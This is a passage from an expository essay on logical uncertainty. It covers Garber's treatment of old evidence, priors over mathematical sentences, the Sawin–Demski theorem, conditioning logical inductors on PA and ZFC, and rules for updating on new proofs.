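The derivation raises the probability of T from 0.4 to about 0.53, although E was certain all along. If the physicist had found that T doesn't entail E, the probability of T would have fallen to 0.20 / 0.62, or about 0.32. The average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62, is 0.4, so the physicist can't expect work on the derivation to favour T.

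The material conditional T → E has probability 1 throughout, because E is certain. Learning the conditional therefore changes no probabilities, so the construction needs a separate sentence for the entailment. The table also fits Russell's case if T states his logical principles and E is "2 + 2 = 4".

Garber's own example starts with a probability of 0.4 for both the theory T and the claim that T entails the evidence E. Learning that T entails E raises the probability of T to 0.75. He also proves that such examples exist for almost any theory and evidence, whatever the starting probabilities of T and the entailment, as long as both are strictly between 0 and 1. Learning the entailment raises the probability of T exactly when the entailment is more probable if T is true than if T is false.

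### Other ways to allow ignorance of logic

Good's amended rule allows a theorem to have a probability below 1 until somebody sees its proof. He later called probabilities that change through thinking alone "evolving", and then "dynamic". For example, a chess player's estimate of a position changes as they look more moves ahead, even though the pieces have not moved. As Garber describes the view, a person who discovers that T entails E must set P(E | T) to 1 and then become as coherent as they can.

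Garber objects that this doesn't determine the new probabilities. Suppose P(T) was 0.4 and P(T and E) was 0.2. After the discovery the two must be equal, but the person can lower P(T) to 0.2, raise P(T and E) to 0.4, or move both to 0.5. Worse, the rule requires no change when E is old evidence, since P(E | T) is already 1. Good could reply that thinking may change a probability even when no rule requires it, but that only allows Einstein's confidence to rise without explaining why it should.

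In 1967 Leonard Savage, one of the founders of modern Bayesian theory, pointed out that someone asked to bet on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply with the theory, even if the calculation cost more than the prize. Ian Hacking answered that year by making coherence depend on what the person has worked out. Once the person recognizes that A implies B, they must be at least as confident of B as of A. Until then, "A is true and B is false" is a possibility for them, even though it is a contradiction. In the Dutch book argument, a loss should therefore count as certain only if it occurs in every case that the person hasn't yet ruled out.

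In *Logical ignorance and logical learning*, Pettigrew (2020) develops Hacking's idea into a full version of Bayesianism. It includes rules for a logically ignorant person's beliefs at a given time and for updating those beliefs when the person learns a logical fact. Pettigrew also distinguishes cases where ignorance of logic is irrational from cases where it isn't.

*Elementary Logic in Linear Space* (Huang, 2020) gives a concrete example of a set of possible cases that includes hidden contradictions. Every sentence of first-order logic is equivalent to a list of alternatives, each of which describes how a limited number of individuals are related. For any given limit there are finitely many such descriptions, but some are contradictory, and no program can identify all of those. Huang treats a logical system as having a fixed amount of plausibility, which deduction redistributes over the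 descriptions.

Haim Gaifman's 1964 definition requires coherence over all sentences at once. In 2004 he proposed a more modest requirement, that a person follow the rules of probability only within a finite set of sentences, given the implications established so far. This resembles the finite list that illustrated Christiano's weaker consistency requirements.

Full coherence is hard to check even for finitely many sentences. Garber's calculator has the same difficulty because it requires certainty about every truth-functional tautology in its language, however hard it is to recognize. The user can reduce the difficulty by entering a complicated sentence as atomic, but then the rules no longer connect it to its parts.

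It is tempting to require people to respect only obvious implications. Nobody who understands the word "and" should be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. But as Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, show, this requirement can't be limited to obvious implications. Suppose A₁ obviously implies A₂, A₂ obviously implies A₃, and so on up to Aₙ. Anyone who respects each step has

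P(A₁) ≤ P(A₂) ≤ … ≤ P(Aₙ),

and so respects the implication from A₁ to Aₙ too, however hard it is to see. Long proofs consist of such steps. Hacking can avoid this result by counting only the implications that a person has actually recognized, but then nothing rules out the mistake about sun and wind in someone who has never compared the two claims.

Elga and Rayo's solution is to give one person several coherent probability functions, each used only in certain conditions. In their example, two people try to complete an English word ending in MT. Both can spell "dreamt" and would recognize that it fits, but only one thinks of it while doing the puzzle. The other has the information for some purposes but not for this one. As a person's attention moves along a chain of reasoning, new obvious facts become available, but the whole chain isn't available at once. Similarly, a physicist could know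 Mercury's orbit when asked about it but not take it into account when judging a new set of equations.

### Does the new sentence mean "entails"?

The most serious objection to Garber's construction is that very little connects the new sentence to entailment. Garber admits in a note that his condition is still satisfied if one reads "A entails B" as "A and B". The table for general relativity excludes that reading, because it gives probability 0.18 to states where T is false and the entailment holds, but many other readings remain possible.

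In fact, the condition does no work in that table. It forbids states in which T is true, T entails E, and E is false, but a physicist who is certain of E has already given those states probability 0. The sentence "it will rain in Berlin tomorrow" would satisfy the same equation in place of "T entails E":

P(T and E and rain) = P(T and rain).

So when E is old evidence, an unrelated sentence, such as a weather forecast, would also satisfy the condition that was supposed to give the new sentence its meaning.

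Garber's general answer to such worries is that the physicist knows what the sentences mean and uses this knowledge when choosing their probabilities, just as a statistician knows what a hypothesis about a drug means even though the formulas contain only a letter. The calculator needn't represent the meaning of "entails" any more than it represents the meaning of "Mercury". This is a reasonable defence of the calculator as a tool, but the person using it still has to do the most interesting work, which is choosing probabilities that fit what the sentences mean.

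One could also add more rules for the new sentences. Garber mentions several that his condition doesn't imply, including a probabilistic version of transitivity, on which "A entails C" is at least as probable as "A entails B and B entails C". But each new rule leaves less room for uncertainty. With transitivity, a person who is certain of every small step in a proof must be certain that its axioms entail its conclusion, even if they have never put the steps together. So the chain that Elga and Rayo describe also arises for the entailment sentences.

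Even without transitivity, Garber's condition requires the last sentence in the chain to be at least as probable as the first if the calculator contains all the steps and the person is certain of each. "The first entails the last" may still have a probability below 1. The construction works best when the person hasn't entered the intermediate steps in the calculator.

The sentence "T entails E" also leaves out how E is derived. Suppose T has five axioms and the proof of E uses only two. The proof then supports those two more directly than the other three, but the sentence doesn't identify them. *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) discusses a general form of this problem. Ordinary conditioning on a proposition leaves all probabilities conditional on that proposition unchanged. Yablo argues that this is a mistake when someone learns both that the proposition is true and something about what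 makes it true, and develops a different updating rule for such cases. A defender of Garber could instead have the physicist condition on a more specific sentence, such as "the first two axioms of T entail E", provided the language already contained that sentence.

### Where do the numbers come from?

The rise from 0.4 to 0.53 depended on choosing 0.5 and 0.3. Swapping these two numbers would make the derivation lower the probability of general relativity. Garber proves that there are assignments in which learning the entailment raises the probability of T, but he notes that the same method yields others in which it lowers that probability or leaves it unchanged. He writes that he found no illuminating general description of when it should raise the probability.

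The physicist can also consider what else T might have predicted. Suppose the calculator contains "T entails not E" as well. Since E is certain, Garber's condition rules out T being true and entailing not E. Suppose also that the physicist gives probability 0.5 to T entailing either E or not E, whether or not T is true. If T is true, it can only entail E, so "T entails E" gets the full 0.5, as in the example. If T is false, part of the 0.5 must go to the possibility that T predicts the wrong orbit. If that part is 0.2, then 0.3 remains for "T entails E", as in the example.

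A successful derivation should support a theory because only a false theory could have given the wrong answer. In 1983 Richard Jeffrey proposed the condition that learning that a theory T has some definite implication about the evidence E does not by itself make T less probable. If this condition holds and there is some chance that T entails not E, then learning that T entails E must raise the probability of T.

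The size of the increase is a matter of judgment. If the false theory could have given any of a hundred equally likely figures for Mercury's orbit, the 0.3 would fall to 0.005, and the derivation would raise T from 0.4 to about 0.99. If Einstein had adjusted the equations until they gave 43 seconds, a false theory would have been almost as likely to fit as a true one, and the increase would be tiny. Scientists make these distinctions but rarely have a way to attach exact numbers to them.

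Later versions of Garber's approach make weaker assumptions about how a theory is related to the evidence. In 2015 Stephan Hartmann and Branden Fitelson replaced "T entails E" with "T explains E" and added a second sentence, "T's best rival explains E". They assume that:

- T is more probable if it alone explains E than if neither theory does;
- T is more probable if it alone explains E than if only the rival does;
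- T is more probable if both explain E than if only the rival does;
- T is at least as probable if both explain E as if neither does.

T is then at least as probable in every case where it explains E as in any case where it doesn't, so discovering the explanation raises T's probability. The proof is correct and covers theories that only make E probable. But the four assumptions come close to stating that explaining E supports T, which is what the proof was supposed to show.

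*Inductive explanation and Garber-style solutions to the problem of old evidence* argues that this solution and a similar one that Jan Sprenger published in the same year are either unsound or insufficiently motivated. Howson's *Putting on the Garber Style?* (2017) finds internal difficulties in both Garber's solution and Hartmann and Fitelson's, and argues that no solution of this type can succeed. Following Roger Rosenkrantz, Howson holds that classical Bayesian theory, which Garber thought he had to modify, can solve the problem directly.

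If Howson is right, Mercury's orbit is no reason to give up logical omniscience. It would still be hard to avoid treating some entailments as uncertain, because a person can also be unsure whether a theory entails something nobody has observed, or whether a set of axioms entails an open conjecture. A classical solution to the problem of old evidence doesn't provide probabilities for those cases.

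### Is it the same kind of uncertainty?

It isn't clear that a probability of 0.5 for an entailment measures the same thing as a probability of 0.5 for rain. An entailment holds in every possible state of the world or in none, while rain may fall in some and not in others. Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane raised this doubt in the title of a 2012 paper, which begins "What Kind of Uncertainty Is That?"

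Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane return to the subject in a set of slides, *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)* (2019). They take Savage's challenge to be how to represent uncertainty so that people can learn from thinking or computing alone. They list two existing kinds of answer. One relaxes the rules about which combinations of events must have probabilities, roughly as Gaifman does with his finite sets. The other uses Good's idea of a statistician whose assistant withholds some of the information, and they associate it with a failure to use all the available evidence.

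The digits of π show why ignoring evidence matters. A person might give "the millionth digit is a 7" a probability of one in ten by treating the digit as a random draw from a long table of digits. That probability is coherent for a random draw, but to reach it the person has set aside the knowledge that the bet is about the millionth digit specifically. The one in ten then expresses ordinary uncertainty about a hypothetical draw, which leaves open whether it is the right degree of belief about the digit itself.

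They propose using rates of incoherence as a guide. A rate of incoherence measures how much a bookmaker can be sure of winning from someone, relative to the size of the bets. If a person sells tickets that pay 1 if a theorem is true, and charges 0.6 for them, the bookmaker can make 0.4 on each. This approach treats 0.6 as a price that is wrong by a certain amount, so there is no need to weaken the definition of coherence to count 0.6 as a coherent probability.

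The person can't calculate this amount without knowing whether the sentence is a theorem. The amount also depends on the measure used. Under Dragonevskiy's measure, which lets the bookmaker trade at most one ticket in total, a person who gives each of the ten possible values of a digit a probability of 0.1 is off by 0.9, because the correct value should have probability 1. Someone who gives each value 0.5 is off by only 0.5. Yet the second person's prices add up to 5, and anybody could exploit them without calculating the digit. Other ways of scaling the loss give different results, so a rate of incoherence can guide beliefs about mathematics only after one has chosen a suitable scale.

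Whatever kind of uncertainty these numbers express, people need something like them to make decisions. Elga and Rayo imagine that Professor Moriarty will set off a bomb unless Dr Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. It is seconds before noon, and Moriarty has accidentally left the answer on a note within easy reach. If Watson had to give every logical truth probability 1, he would already be certain of the answer and would gain nothing by looking at the note. If the problem is a yes-or-no question and Watson gives each answer a probability of 0.5, looking raises his chance of survival from one half to almost 1.

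## Can a whole system of axioms be conditioned on?

The probability of φ conditional on a theory T is P(φ and T) / P(T). A physicist can write general relativity as a single sentence and use it as T, but PA and ZFC have infinitely many axioms. To condition on PA, a reasoner must first assign a probability to all of its axioms being true together. That probability can easily be zero, and the ratio is then 0/0, which is undefined.

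### Infinitely many small doubts

Let Aₙ be the conjunction of the first n axioms of T. Adding an axiom never makes the conjunction more probable, so P(Aₙ) converges to a limit as n grows. This limit is the probability of the whole theory, P(T).

Suppose a reasoner gives every axiom a probability of 0.99 and treats the axioms as independent. The probability that the first 100 are all true is then about 0.37. For the first 1,000 it is about 0.00004, and for the whole infinite list it is zero. If each axiom instead has a probability of 0.999999, the decline is slower, but the probability of the whole list is still zero.

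The probability of T stays above zero if the uncertainties of the axioms shrink fast enough. If the reasoner gives the first axiom an uncertainty of 0.05, the second 0.025, and so on, halving each time, the uncertainties add up to 0.1. By Edgington's rule, the uncertainty of a conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises, so every Aₙ has a probability of at least 0.9, and so does T. This holds whether or not the axioms are independent.

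Independence is a strange assumption for PA anyway, because all but a handful of its axioms are instances of the principle of induction, and a person who doubts them usually doubts the principle. If this person is 99% sure that induction holds for every property the language can express, the induction axioms together have a probability of at least 0.99. Some logicians accept induction for properties that a computation can check, but are wary of it for properties whose definitions refer to all numbers at once. Even they would probably not treat the axioms as independent.

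The definition of conditional probability makes this more precise. Since T includes its first n axioms,

P(T | Aₙ) = P(T) / P(Aₙ).

If P(T) is above zero, this ratio approaches 1 as n grows. A reasoner who gives an infinite theory a positive probability must therefore, after accepting enough of its axioms, become almost certain of the rest. The reasoner who treats the axioms as independent could accept a million instances of induction and still be only 99% sure of the next.

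Conditioning on a finite part of the theory can therefore be good enough. P(φ | Aₙ) differs from P(φ | T) by at most P(not T | Aₙ), for the same reason that treating a single axiom as certain changes any probability by at most the doubt about that axiom. In the example with halving doubts, this difference is at most about 0.0001 after ten axioms.

When P(T) is zero, defining P(φ | T) as the limit of P(φ | Aₙ) can give a result that depends on the order of the axioms. Suppose φ has a probability of 0.5 and T consists of two infinite families of axioms. Each axiom in the first family is certain if φ is true and has a probability of 0.5 if φ is false. For the second family it is the other way round. The axioms are independent given whether φ is true. Accepting an axiom from the first family then doubles the odds on φ, and accepting one from the second halves them. If the reasoner takes two axioms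 from the first family for every one from the second, the probability of φ approaches 1. If the proportions are reversed, it approaches 0, even though both lists eventually include every axiom of T. When P(T) is above zero, the limit is P(φ and T) / P(T) in any order.

### A theory drawn at random

*Logical Prior Probability* (Demski, 2012) proposes a way to assign probabilities to sentences before any evidence comes in. A simple random grammar produces sentences one symbol at a time, which makes short sentences more likely than long ones. An endless process draws sentences from this grammar and keeps only those consistent with everything it has kept so far. The prior probability of a sentence is the chance that the process eventually keeps it.

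Demski proves that these probabilities are consistent with logic. A provable sentence cannot contradict a consistent set, so the process keeps it as soon as it comes up, and it is practically certain to come up eventually. The process never keeps a contradiction. If A implies B and the process has kept A, it can never keep anything that rules out B. It will therefore eventually keep B, so B is at least as probable as A.

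If a sentence H is independent of everything kept so far, the outcome depends on whether the process draws H or "not H" first. Suppose the grammar produces H with probability 0.0004 on each draw, and the longer sentence "not H" with probability 0.0001. If no other sentence settles the question first, the process keeps H with probability 0.8. The prior therefore tends to give higher probability to sentences that are shorter to write, and their length depends partly on the choice of symbols.

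Any consistent sentence has a positive probability, because it might be the first one drawn. This also helps with infinite theories, since a single sentence can imply infinitely many axioms if the language has extra symbols. In the 1950s Stephen Kleene, and then William Craig and Robert Vaught, showed how to add predicates and replace an infinite list of axioms with a finite one that proves exactly the same theorems in the original vocabulary. The method works for any computably enumerable theory with no finite models, including PA and ZFC. Von Neumann–Bernays–Gödel set theory similarly needs only finitely many axioms because it describes classes as well as sets, and it proves the same theorems about sets as ZFC.

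Demski's language has an unlimited supply of predicates, so if PA is consistent, some consistent sentence in the language implies every axiom of PA. PA is therefore at least as probable as that sentence.

The forum post *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a modified version that gets the same result more directly. It feeds random bits to a universal machine, a computer that can run any program, and reads the output as a possibly infinite list of sentences. If the whole list is consistent with the sentences kept so far, the process adds all of it at once. Suppose a program of 1,000 bits prints the axioms of PA forever. The first draw then produces this program with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹. The definition of conditional probability requires only that this number be positive.

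Nobody can run either process exactly, because no program can always tell whether a set of sentences is consistent. But Demski shows how to approximate the original prior. To estimate the probability of A, a program draws sentences until either A or its negation appears. After each draw, it spends a limited time looking for a contradiction and removes the latest sentence if it finds one. It then records which one appeared, A or its negation, raises the time limit and starts again. A long enough search finds any contradiction, so undetected ones become rarer as the limit rises. The proportion of rounds that end with A approaches A's prior probability.

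These approximations also allow for ignorance of logic. If a proof is too long to find in time, the program treats its conclusion like any unproved sentence and assigns it a probability based on how well it fits the evidence. However, convergence guarantees little about the probabilities at any particular stage. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that a reasoner can be coherent in the limit while giving 100% to each of two incompatible claims about a program's output until it has run that program.

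### Learning a generalization from its instances

Another shortcoming Demski mentions is that seeing more and more instances of a generalization does not necessarily bring its probability to 1. *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues, 2012) constructs a prior for which this does happen, for a wide class of generalizations.

The key requirement, called the Gaifman condition after Haim Gaifman, is that the probability of "everything is F" equals the limit of the probabilities of "t₁ is F", "t₁ and t₂ are F", and so on, where t₁, t₂, … cover everything that can be named in the language. A generalization is then exactly as probable as the infinite theory made up of its instances.

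Let U be the generalization and Iₙ the conjunction of its first n instances. Since U implies Iₙ,

P(U | Iₙ) = P(U) / P(Iₙ).

Suppose P(U) is 0.2. Under the Gaifman condition, P(Iₙ) falls towards 0.2 as n grows, so P(U | Iₙ) rises towards 1. If P(Iₙ) fell only to 0.25, P(U | Iₙ) would never exceed 0.8. The extra 0.05 would be the probability that U is false but every exception to it is an object without a name.

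In arithmetic, this possibility comes from non-standard numbers. PA's axioms are true of 0, 1, 2 and so on, but also of larger structures that contain "numbers" beyond all of these. Hutter and colleagues give an extreme example, with simpler axioms that don't mention addition or multiplication. All the probability goes to a structure where one non-standard number is the only exception to the generalization. Every instance for an ordinary number then has probability 1, while the generalization has probability 0.

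The Gaifman condition isn't enough on its own, because if P(U) is zero, no number of instances can raise it. Hutter and colleagues therefore add a condition named after Antoine Augustin Cournot, which gives a positive probability to every sentence that is true under at least one "separating" interpretation. Roughly, an interpretation is separating if any two different functions give different results for some input the language can name, so a false universal hypothesis always has an exception with a name. Hutter and colleagues prove that a probability assignment meets both conditions exactly when it can confirm every universal hypothesis that is true under some separating interpretation.

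They prove that such assignments exist by constructing one. They list all the sentences that are true under some separating interpretation and choose one such interpretation for each. The ith interpretation gets a weight of 1/(i(i + 1)), so the first gets 1/2, the second 1/6, and the third 1/12. These weights add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the interpretations under which it is true. Every sentence on the list has a positive probability because it is true under at least the interpretation chosen for it.

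Hutter and colleagues avoid the infinite list of induction axioms by using higher-order logic, which can quantify over properties as well as numbers. This reduces the Peano axioms to three sentences: zero is not the successor of any number, different numbers have different successors, and induction holds for all properties. Their conjunction is true of the natural numbers, so it has a positive probability, and a reasoner can condition on it in the usual way.

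But no computer can carry out this construction. Hutter and colleagues describe a related procedure that assigns probabilities to sentences one at a time, and note that it is not an algorithm, because no program can decide which sentences can be true. Garrabrant and colleagues credit Will Sawin and Abram Demski with proving that the prior has no computable approximation either.

Sawin and Demski's theorem came out of a workshop in July 2013, and MIRI released their report in December 2014. The theorem concerns two kinds of arithmetical statement. A Π₁ statement has the form "every number passes this test", where the test is one a computer can carry out. An example is Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π₂ statement has the form "for every number, there is another that passes this test in relation to it". An example is the twin prime conjecture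 that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. Sawin and Demski proved that if a computable sequence of probabilities approaches 1 for every true Π₁ statement and has some plausible coherence properties, it must approach arbitrarily low values for some short, true Π₂ statements.

A self-referential sentence shows why. Suppose a program assigns every sentence a probability each day, these probabilities converge to coherent limits, and the limit is 1 for every true Π₁ statement. Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence G stating that the program gives G a probability below 0.01 on infinitely many days. This is a Π₂ statement because it means that after every day there is a later one on which the probability is below 0.01.

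Suppose G is false. Then after some day N, the program always gives G a probability of at least 0.01. This is a true Π₁ statement, so its probability approaches 1. But it implies that G is false, so the probability of G approaches 0 and eventually falls below 0.01, a contradiction. G is therefore true, and the program gives it a probability below 0.01 infinitely often, so the limit of that probability is at most 0.01. The same argument works with any smaller positive number.

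The prior of Hutter and colleagues gives every truth of arithmetic probability 1 conditional on the Peano axioms, at least if the language has no names for non-standard numbers. The theorem rules out a computable approximation to this prior, because its probabilities would have to approach 1 for both true Π₁ and true Π₂ statements.

A computable approximation must therefore keep the probability of some true generalizations below 1, even if every instance is provable. Demski's prior does this, and so does a logical inductor over PA. If PA does not prove its own consistency, the inductor's probability that PA is consistent stays below 1 in the limit.

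### Conditioning a logical inductor on PA

A logical inductor, a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit, also gives positive probability to infinite theories. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate how a market could fail to do this, using an example with only pure logic in its background. The language includes ∈, the set membership symbol, but the background has no axioms about it. If the market settled on probability 1/2 for each of ZFC's infinitely many axioms and treated them as independent, ZFC as a whole would have probability zero.

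The Non-Dogmatism theorem doesn't exclude this, because it applies only to one sentence at a time. Another result in the same paper gives a lower bound on the limiting probability of any sentence that the background does not refute, but the bound shrinks as the sentence becomes harder to describe. It therefore approaches zero for longer and longer conjunctions of axioms.

Theorem 4.6.3, which they call Uniform Non-Dogmatism, closes the gap. Take any computably enumerable list of sentences φ₁, φ₂, φ₃, … that is consistent with the background theory. There is then a single number ε above zero such that

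P∞(φₙ) ≥ ε for every n.

If φₙ is the conjunction of the first n axioms of ZFC, and ZFC is consistent, then the probability of ZFC as a whole is at least ε.

The proof for a single sentence carries over, except that the trader now buys shares in different conjunctions. If the limiting prices of the conjunctions came arbitrarily close to zero, a trader that halves its spending with each purchase would keep finding conjunctions cheap enough to buy. Since ZFC is consistent, the traders can never rule out that all the axioms are true and every share is worth a dollar, so this trader would exploit the market.

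Conditional probabilities need a small adjustment, because the prices on a given day may not be coherent. Definition 4.7.1 sets

Pₙ(φ | ψ) = Pₙ(φ and ψ) / Pₙ(ψ) if Pₙ(φ and ψ) is less than Pₙ(ψ), and 1 otherwise.

This also sets 0/0 to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues adopt this unusual convention for convenience, but they note that one could defend it on the grounds that anything follows from a contradiction.

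By Theorem 4.7.2 (Closure Under Conditioning), the daily prices conditional on ψ form a logical inductor over the original background plus ψ. The theorem also covers any infinite sequence of axioms ψ₁, ψ₂, ψ₃, … that is efficiently computable. Conditioning the first day's prices on ψ₁, the second day's on "ψ₁ and ψ₂", and the nth day's on the first n axioms produces a logical inductor over the background plus all the ψ's.

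A bet that is called off if ψ is false helps to explain why. Suppose "φ and ψ" costs 30 cents and ψ costs 50 cents, so the price of φ conditional on ψ is 60 cents. A trader who buys one share of "φ and ψ" and sells 0.6 of a share of ψ pays nothing on net. If ψ is false, both shares are worthless and the trader breaks even. If ψ is true, the trader gains 40 cents when φ is true and loses 60 cents when φ is false, just as if they had bought φ for 60 cents. Anyone who could exploit the conditional prices could therefore use trades like this to exploit the original market, but the original market can't be exploited.

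Garrabrant and colleagues apply this to PA. If we start with a logical inductor that has no background axioms and condition it on the axioms of PA, adding one each day, we get a logical inductor for PA. It has all the properties of one that held the axioms fixed from the start. The original inductor never becomes certain of the axioms.

This gives the 2014 author's "probabilities conditional on axioms" a precise meaning, even for theories with infinitely many axioms. It also lets one market cover rival theories. With only pure logic in the background, the same prices give probabilities conditional on ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis and on ZFC plus its negation. The market also determines the weight of each theory, which the person who averaged two separate markets had to supply. These weights aren't evidence for either theory, since a differently built logical inductor may give different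 weights.

Without axioms or other sentences to constrain it, the symbol ∈ in such a market could stand for any relation. So ε is a lower bound on the probability that an unspecified relation satisfies ZFC, which is different from the probability that ZFC is true of sets. Good's distinction between meaningless symbols and propositions one can believe applies here. The conditional probability of φ given ZFC avoids this problem because the axioms specify how ∈ behaves. But for observations to count for or against PA, the language must also connect its symbols to the world, for example by stating what a calculator displays when it adds two numbers.

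### Why a universal semimeasure doesn't work

The prior behind Solomonoff induction, a universal semimeasure M, may seem simpler to use. M assigns each string of bits the probability that a universal machine, fed random bits, prints output starting with that string. It is only a semimeasure because some programs stop printing, so the probabilities of a string's possible continuations can add up to less than the probability of the string itself. Up to a constant factor, M gives every sequence at least as much probability as any computable prediction method does.

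To apply M to logic, one could number all the sentences, let the nth bit represent whether the nth sentence is true, and condition on the bits for the axioms. Demski explains that this fails because M contains no information about what the bits mean. Conditioning on a set of sentences does not give their logical consequences probability 1 or rule out the sentences that contradict them. The programs behind M also print their bits in order, whereas a theorem prover may prove the millionth sentence long before it settles the tenth, and it may never settle the tenth.

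Garrabrant and colleagues identify a deeper obstacle, which is that M gives zero probability to the set of all complete consistent extensions of PA. If this probability were positive, a machine fed random bits would have some chance of printing such an extension, and no machine can have such a chance.

To see why, suppose the chance were 0.9. Given any sentence, a program could run the machine on all bit strings of length 1, 2, 3 and so on, until at least 40% of the strings of one length gave the same answer, "true" or "false". This must happen eventually, because the successful 90% always give an answer. At most 10% can contradict PA, so the program would answer "true" if PA proves the sentence and "false" if PA refutes it. The program would thus separate the theorems of PA from the sentences PA refutes, which is known to be impossible. The same argument rules out any smaller positive chance,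 because some choice of the first few bits raises the chance to 0.9 or more.

Therefore, if a reasoner conditions M on more axioms of PA each day and counts only the consistent ways of satisfying them, the probability in the denominator goes to zero. The conditional probabilities may then have no sensible limit, as the two families of axioms showed.

A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because its probabilities can fall as well as rise as they converge, so a program can approach their limits without being able to draw an extension at random from them. By contrast, a program can approximate M from below with guesses that never fall, which would make such a draw possible.

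A logical inductor can give PA a positive probability and still learn from experience. Suppose the language includes symbols b₁, b₂, b₃ and so on, which do not appear in the background theory and stand for a series of yes-or-no observations. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that, apart from a constant factor, a logical inductor in the limit gives every finite series of observations at least as much probability as M does. It gives some series more, by factors that have no upper limit. The modified version of Demski's prior may learn from experience less well. *A Problem with the Modified Demski Prior* argues that it lacks the good properties of Solomonoff induction on empirical problems, though the argument is only a proof sketch with an acknowledged hole at the end.

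### Conditional prices on a particular day

Closure Under Conditioning applies to the whole sequence of prices, and a logical inductor may have absurd prices on any finite number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues give an example in which the market's prices on day 17 don't yet reflect how "and" works for two particular sentences. "φ and ψ" has a price of 0.12 and ψ has a price of 0.01, so the conditional probability of φ given ψ is 0.12 divided by 0.01, or 1,200%.

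The definition caps this at 1, which is a valid probability but no more sensible. If "not φ and ψ" also has a price above 0.01 that day, then φ and its negation both have probability 1 conditional on ψ. Later trading corrects such errors, but no theorem establishes how soon.

Small denominators make this worse. Suppose the limiting probability of ψ is 0.001 and that of "φ and ψ" is 0.0005, so the probability of φ conditional on ψ should be 0.5. If each price may still be off by 0.0005, the price of "φ and ψ" could be 0, which makes the conditional probability 0. It could also be 0.001 while the price of ψ is 0.0005, which makes the conditional probability 200% before the cap. So prices that are accurate to three decimal places can be useless for estimating the conditional probability. The theorem guarantees only that the probability of PA has some lower bound above zero, which might be as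 small as 10⁻³⁰¹. Someone who only wants to know what PA implies would do better to put its axioms in the background from the start, since this avoids the division.

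## What a new proof should do to belief in the axioms

The chemist in the opening section gave certain physical laws (A) a probability of 0.80, including 0.32 for the possibility that the laws are correct but the two molecules do not bind. Suppose a colleague now derives binding (φ) from the laws. The chemist must give that possibility probability 0 and decide where to move the 0.32.

One option, which we can call rescaling, is to condition on the material conditional A → φ. The chemist deletes the 0.32 and divides the other three numbers in the table by their total, 0.68. The probability of the laws falls to 0.48/0.68, or about 0.71, and the probability of binding rises from 0.54 to about 0.79. The other option, transfer, is to set P(φ | A) to 1 and leave P(A) unchanged. The chemist moves the 0.32 to the case where the laws are correct and the molecules bind, so the probability of the laws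 stays at 0.80 and the probability of binding rises to 0.86.

If the chemist had been certain of the laws, the only entries in the table would have been 0.60 for binding and 0.40 for not binding. Both rules would then raise the probability of binding to 1 and leave that of the laws at 1. The two rules therefore give the same result in any formalism that gives its axioms probability 1.

### Rescaling and transfer

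Rescaling is ordinary Bayesian conditioning, and it keeps the proportions between the cases that the proof leaves open. Learning that a hidden card is not a heart gives no reason to start favouring spades over clubs, and the proof likewise seems to give the chemist no reason to start favouring one remaining case over another.

Rescaling also gives the same answer however one states the result. A proof of φ from A is also a proof of "not A" from "not φ". If the chemist applies transfer to the second version, the probability of "not φ" stays at 0.46 and the 0.32 moves to the case where both A and φ are false. The probability of A then falls to 0.48. So transfer works only if the chemist has already decided that A is the axiom and φ the consequence, a distinction that logic does not make.

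Transfer is least convincing when the consequence is hard to believe. In 1924 Stefan Banach and Alfred Tarski used the axiom of choice to prove that one can divide a solid ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Suppose someone gives the axiom a probability of 0.8, and gives the doubling a probability of 0.05 whether or not the axiom is true. After the proof, transfer leaves the axiom at 0.8 and raises the doubling to 0.81. Rescaling lowers the axiom to about 0.17 and raises the doubling only to about 0.21. Most mathematicians kept the axiom and got used to the theorem, but trusting the axiom less would also have been reasonable.

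There is also a strong argument for transfer. Suppose the laws and the known facts settle whether the molecules bind, so that a long enough calculation will yield a proof of φ or a proof of "not φ". If the calculation predicts binding, rescaling lowers the probability of the laws to 0.71. If it predicts the opposite, rescaling deletes the 0.48 instead, and the probability of the laws falls to 0.32/0.52, or about 0.62. The chemist would know in advance that finishing the calculation will make the laws less credible whatever the result, but working out what a law implies should not by itself count against it.

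This happens because A → φ and A → not φ are both true if the laws are false. A → φ has a probability of 0.6 if the laws are correct and 1 if they are not, so conditioning on it can never raise the probability of the laws. A proof is different because the laws can be false without anyone being able to derive binding from them.

Garber's separate sentence for "A entails φ" can express this difference. Suppose the chemist thinks the calculation has a 0.6 chance of predicting binding whether or not the laws are correct, and that if the laws are wrong, the prediction is irrelevant to what the molecules do. Conditioning on "A entails φ" then leaves the probability of the laws at 0.80 and raises that of binding to 0.86, as transfer does. If false laws had only a 0.3 chance of predicting binding, the probability of the laws would rise to about 0.89. If false laws were certain to predict binding,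 it would fall to 0.71, as under rescaling. So transfer and rescaling correspond to different opinions about how likely the proof was if the axioms are false, and the chemist's table does not contain that opinion.

Philosophers have had similar trouble with updating on "if … then" statements. McNamara (2024) quotes Brian Skyrms's 1980 complaint that Bayesians have "no clear conception" of how to do it, and a similar remark by Igor Douven from 2012. Under Richard Jeffrey's rule, the usual generalization of conditioning, a person chooses new probabilities for a set of exclusive cases and keeps probabilities conditional on each case unchanged. Transfer fits this rule if the chemist chooses 0.80 for "A and φ", 0 for "A and not φ", and 0.20 for "not A", but the rule does not determine those numbers.

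### New axioms and new evidence

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant ran into a related problem while looking for good prior probabilities for mathematical sentences. In *The Two-Update Problem, Part 1*, Demski explains that they kept finding two ways to update on a sentence. A reasoner can condition on it, or add it to the axioms and construct the prior again. The two methods gave different results for every prior they tried.

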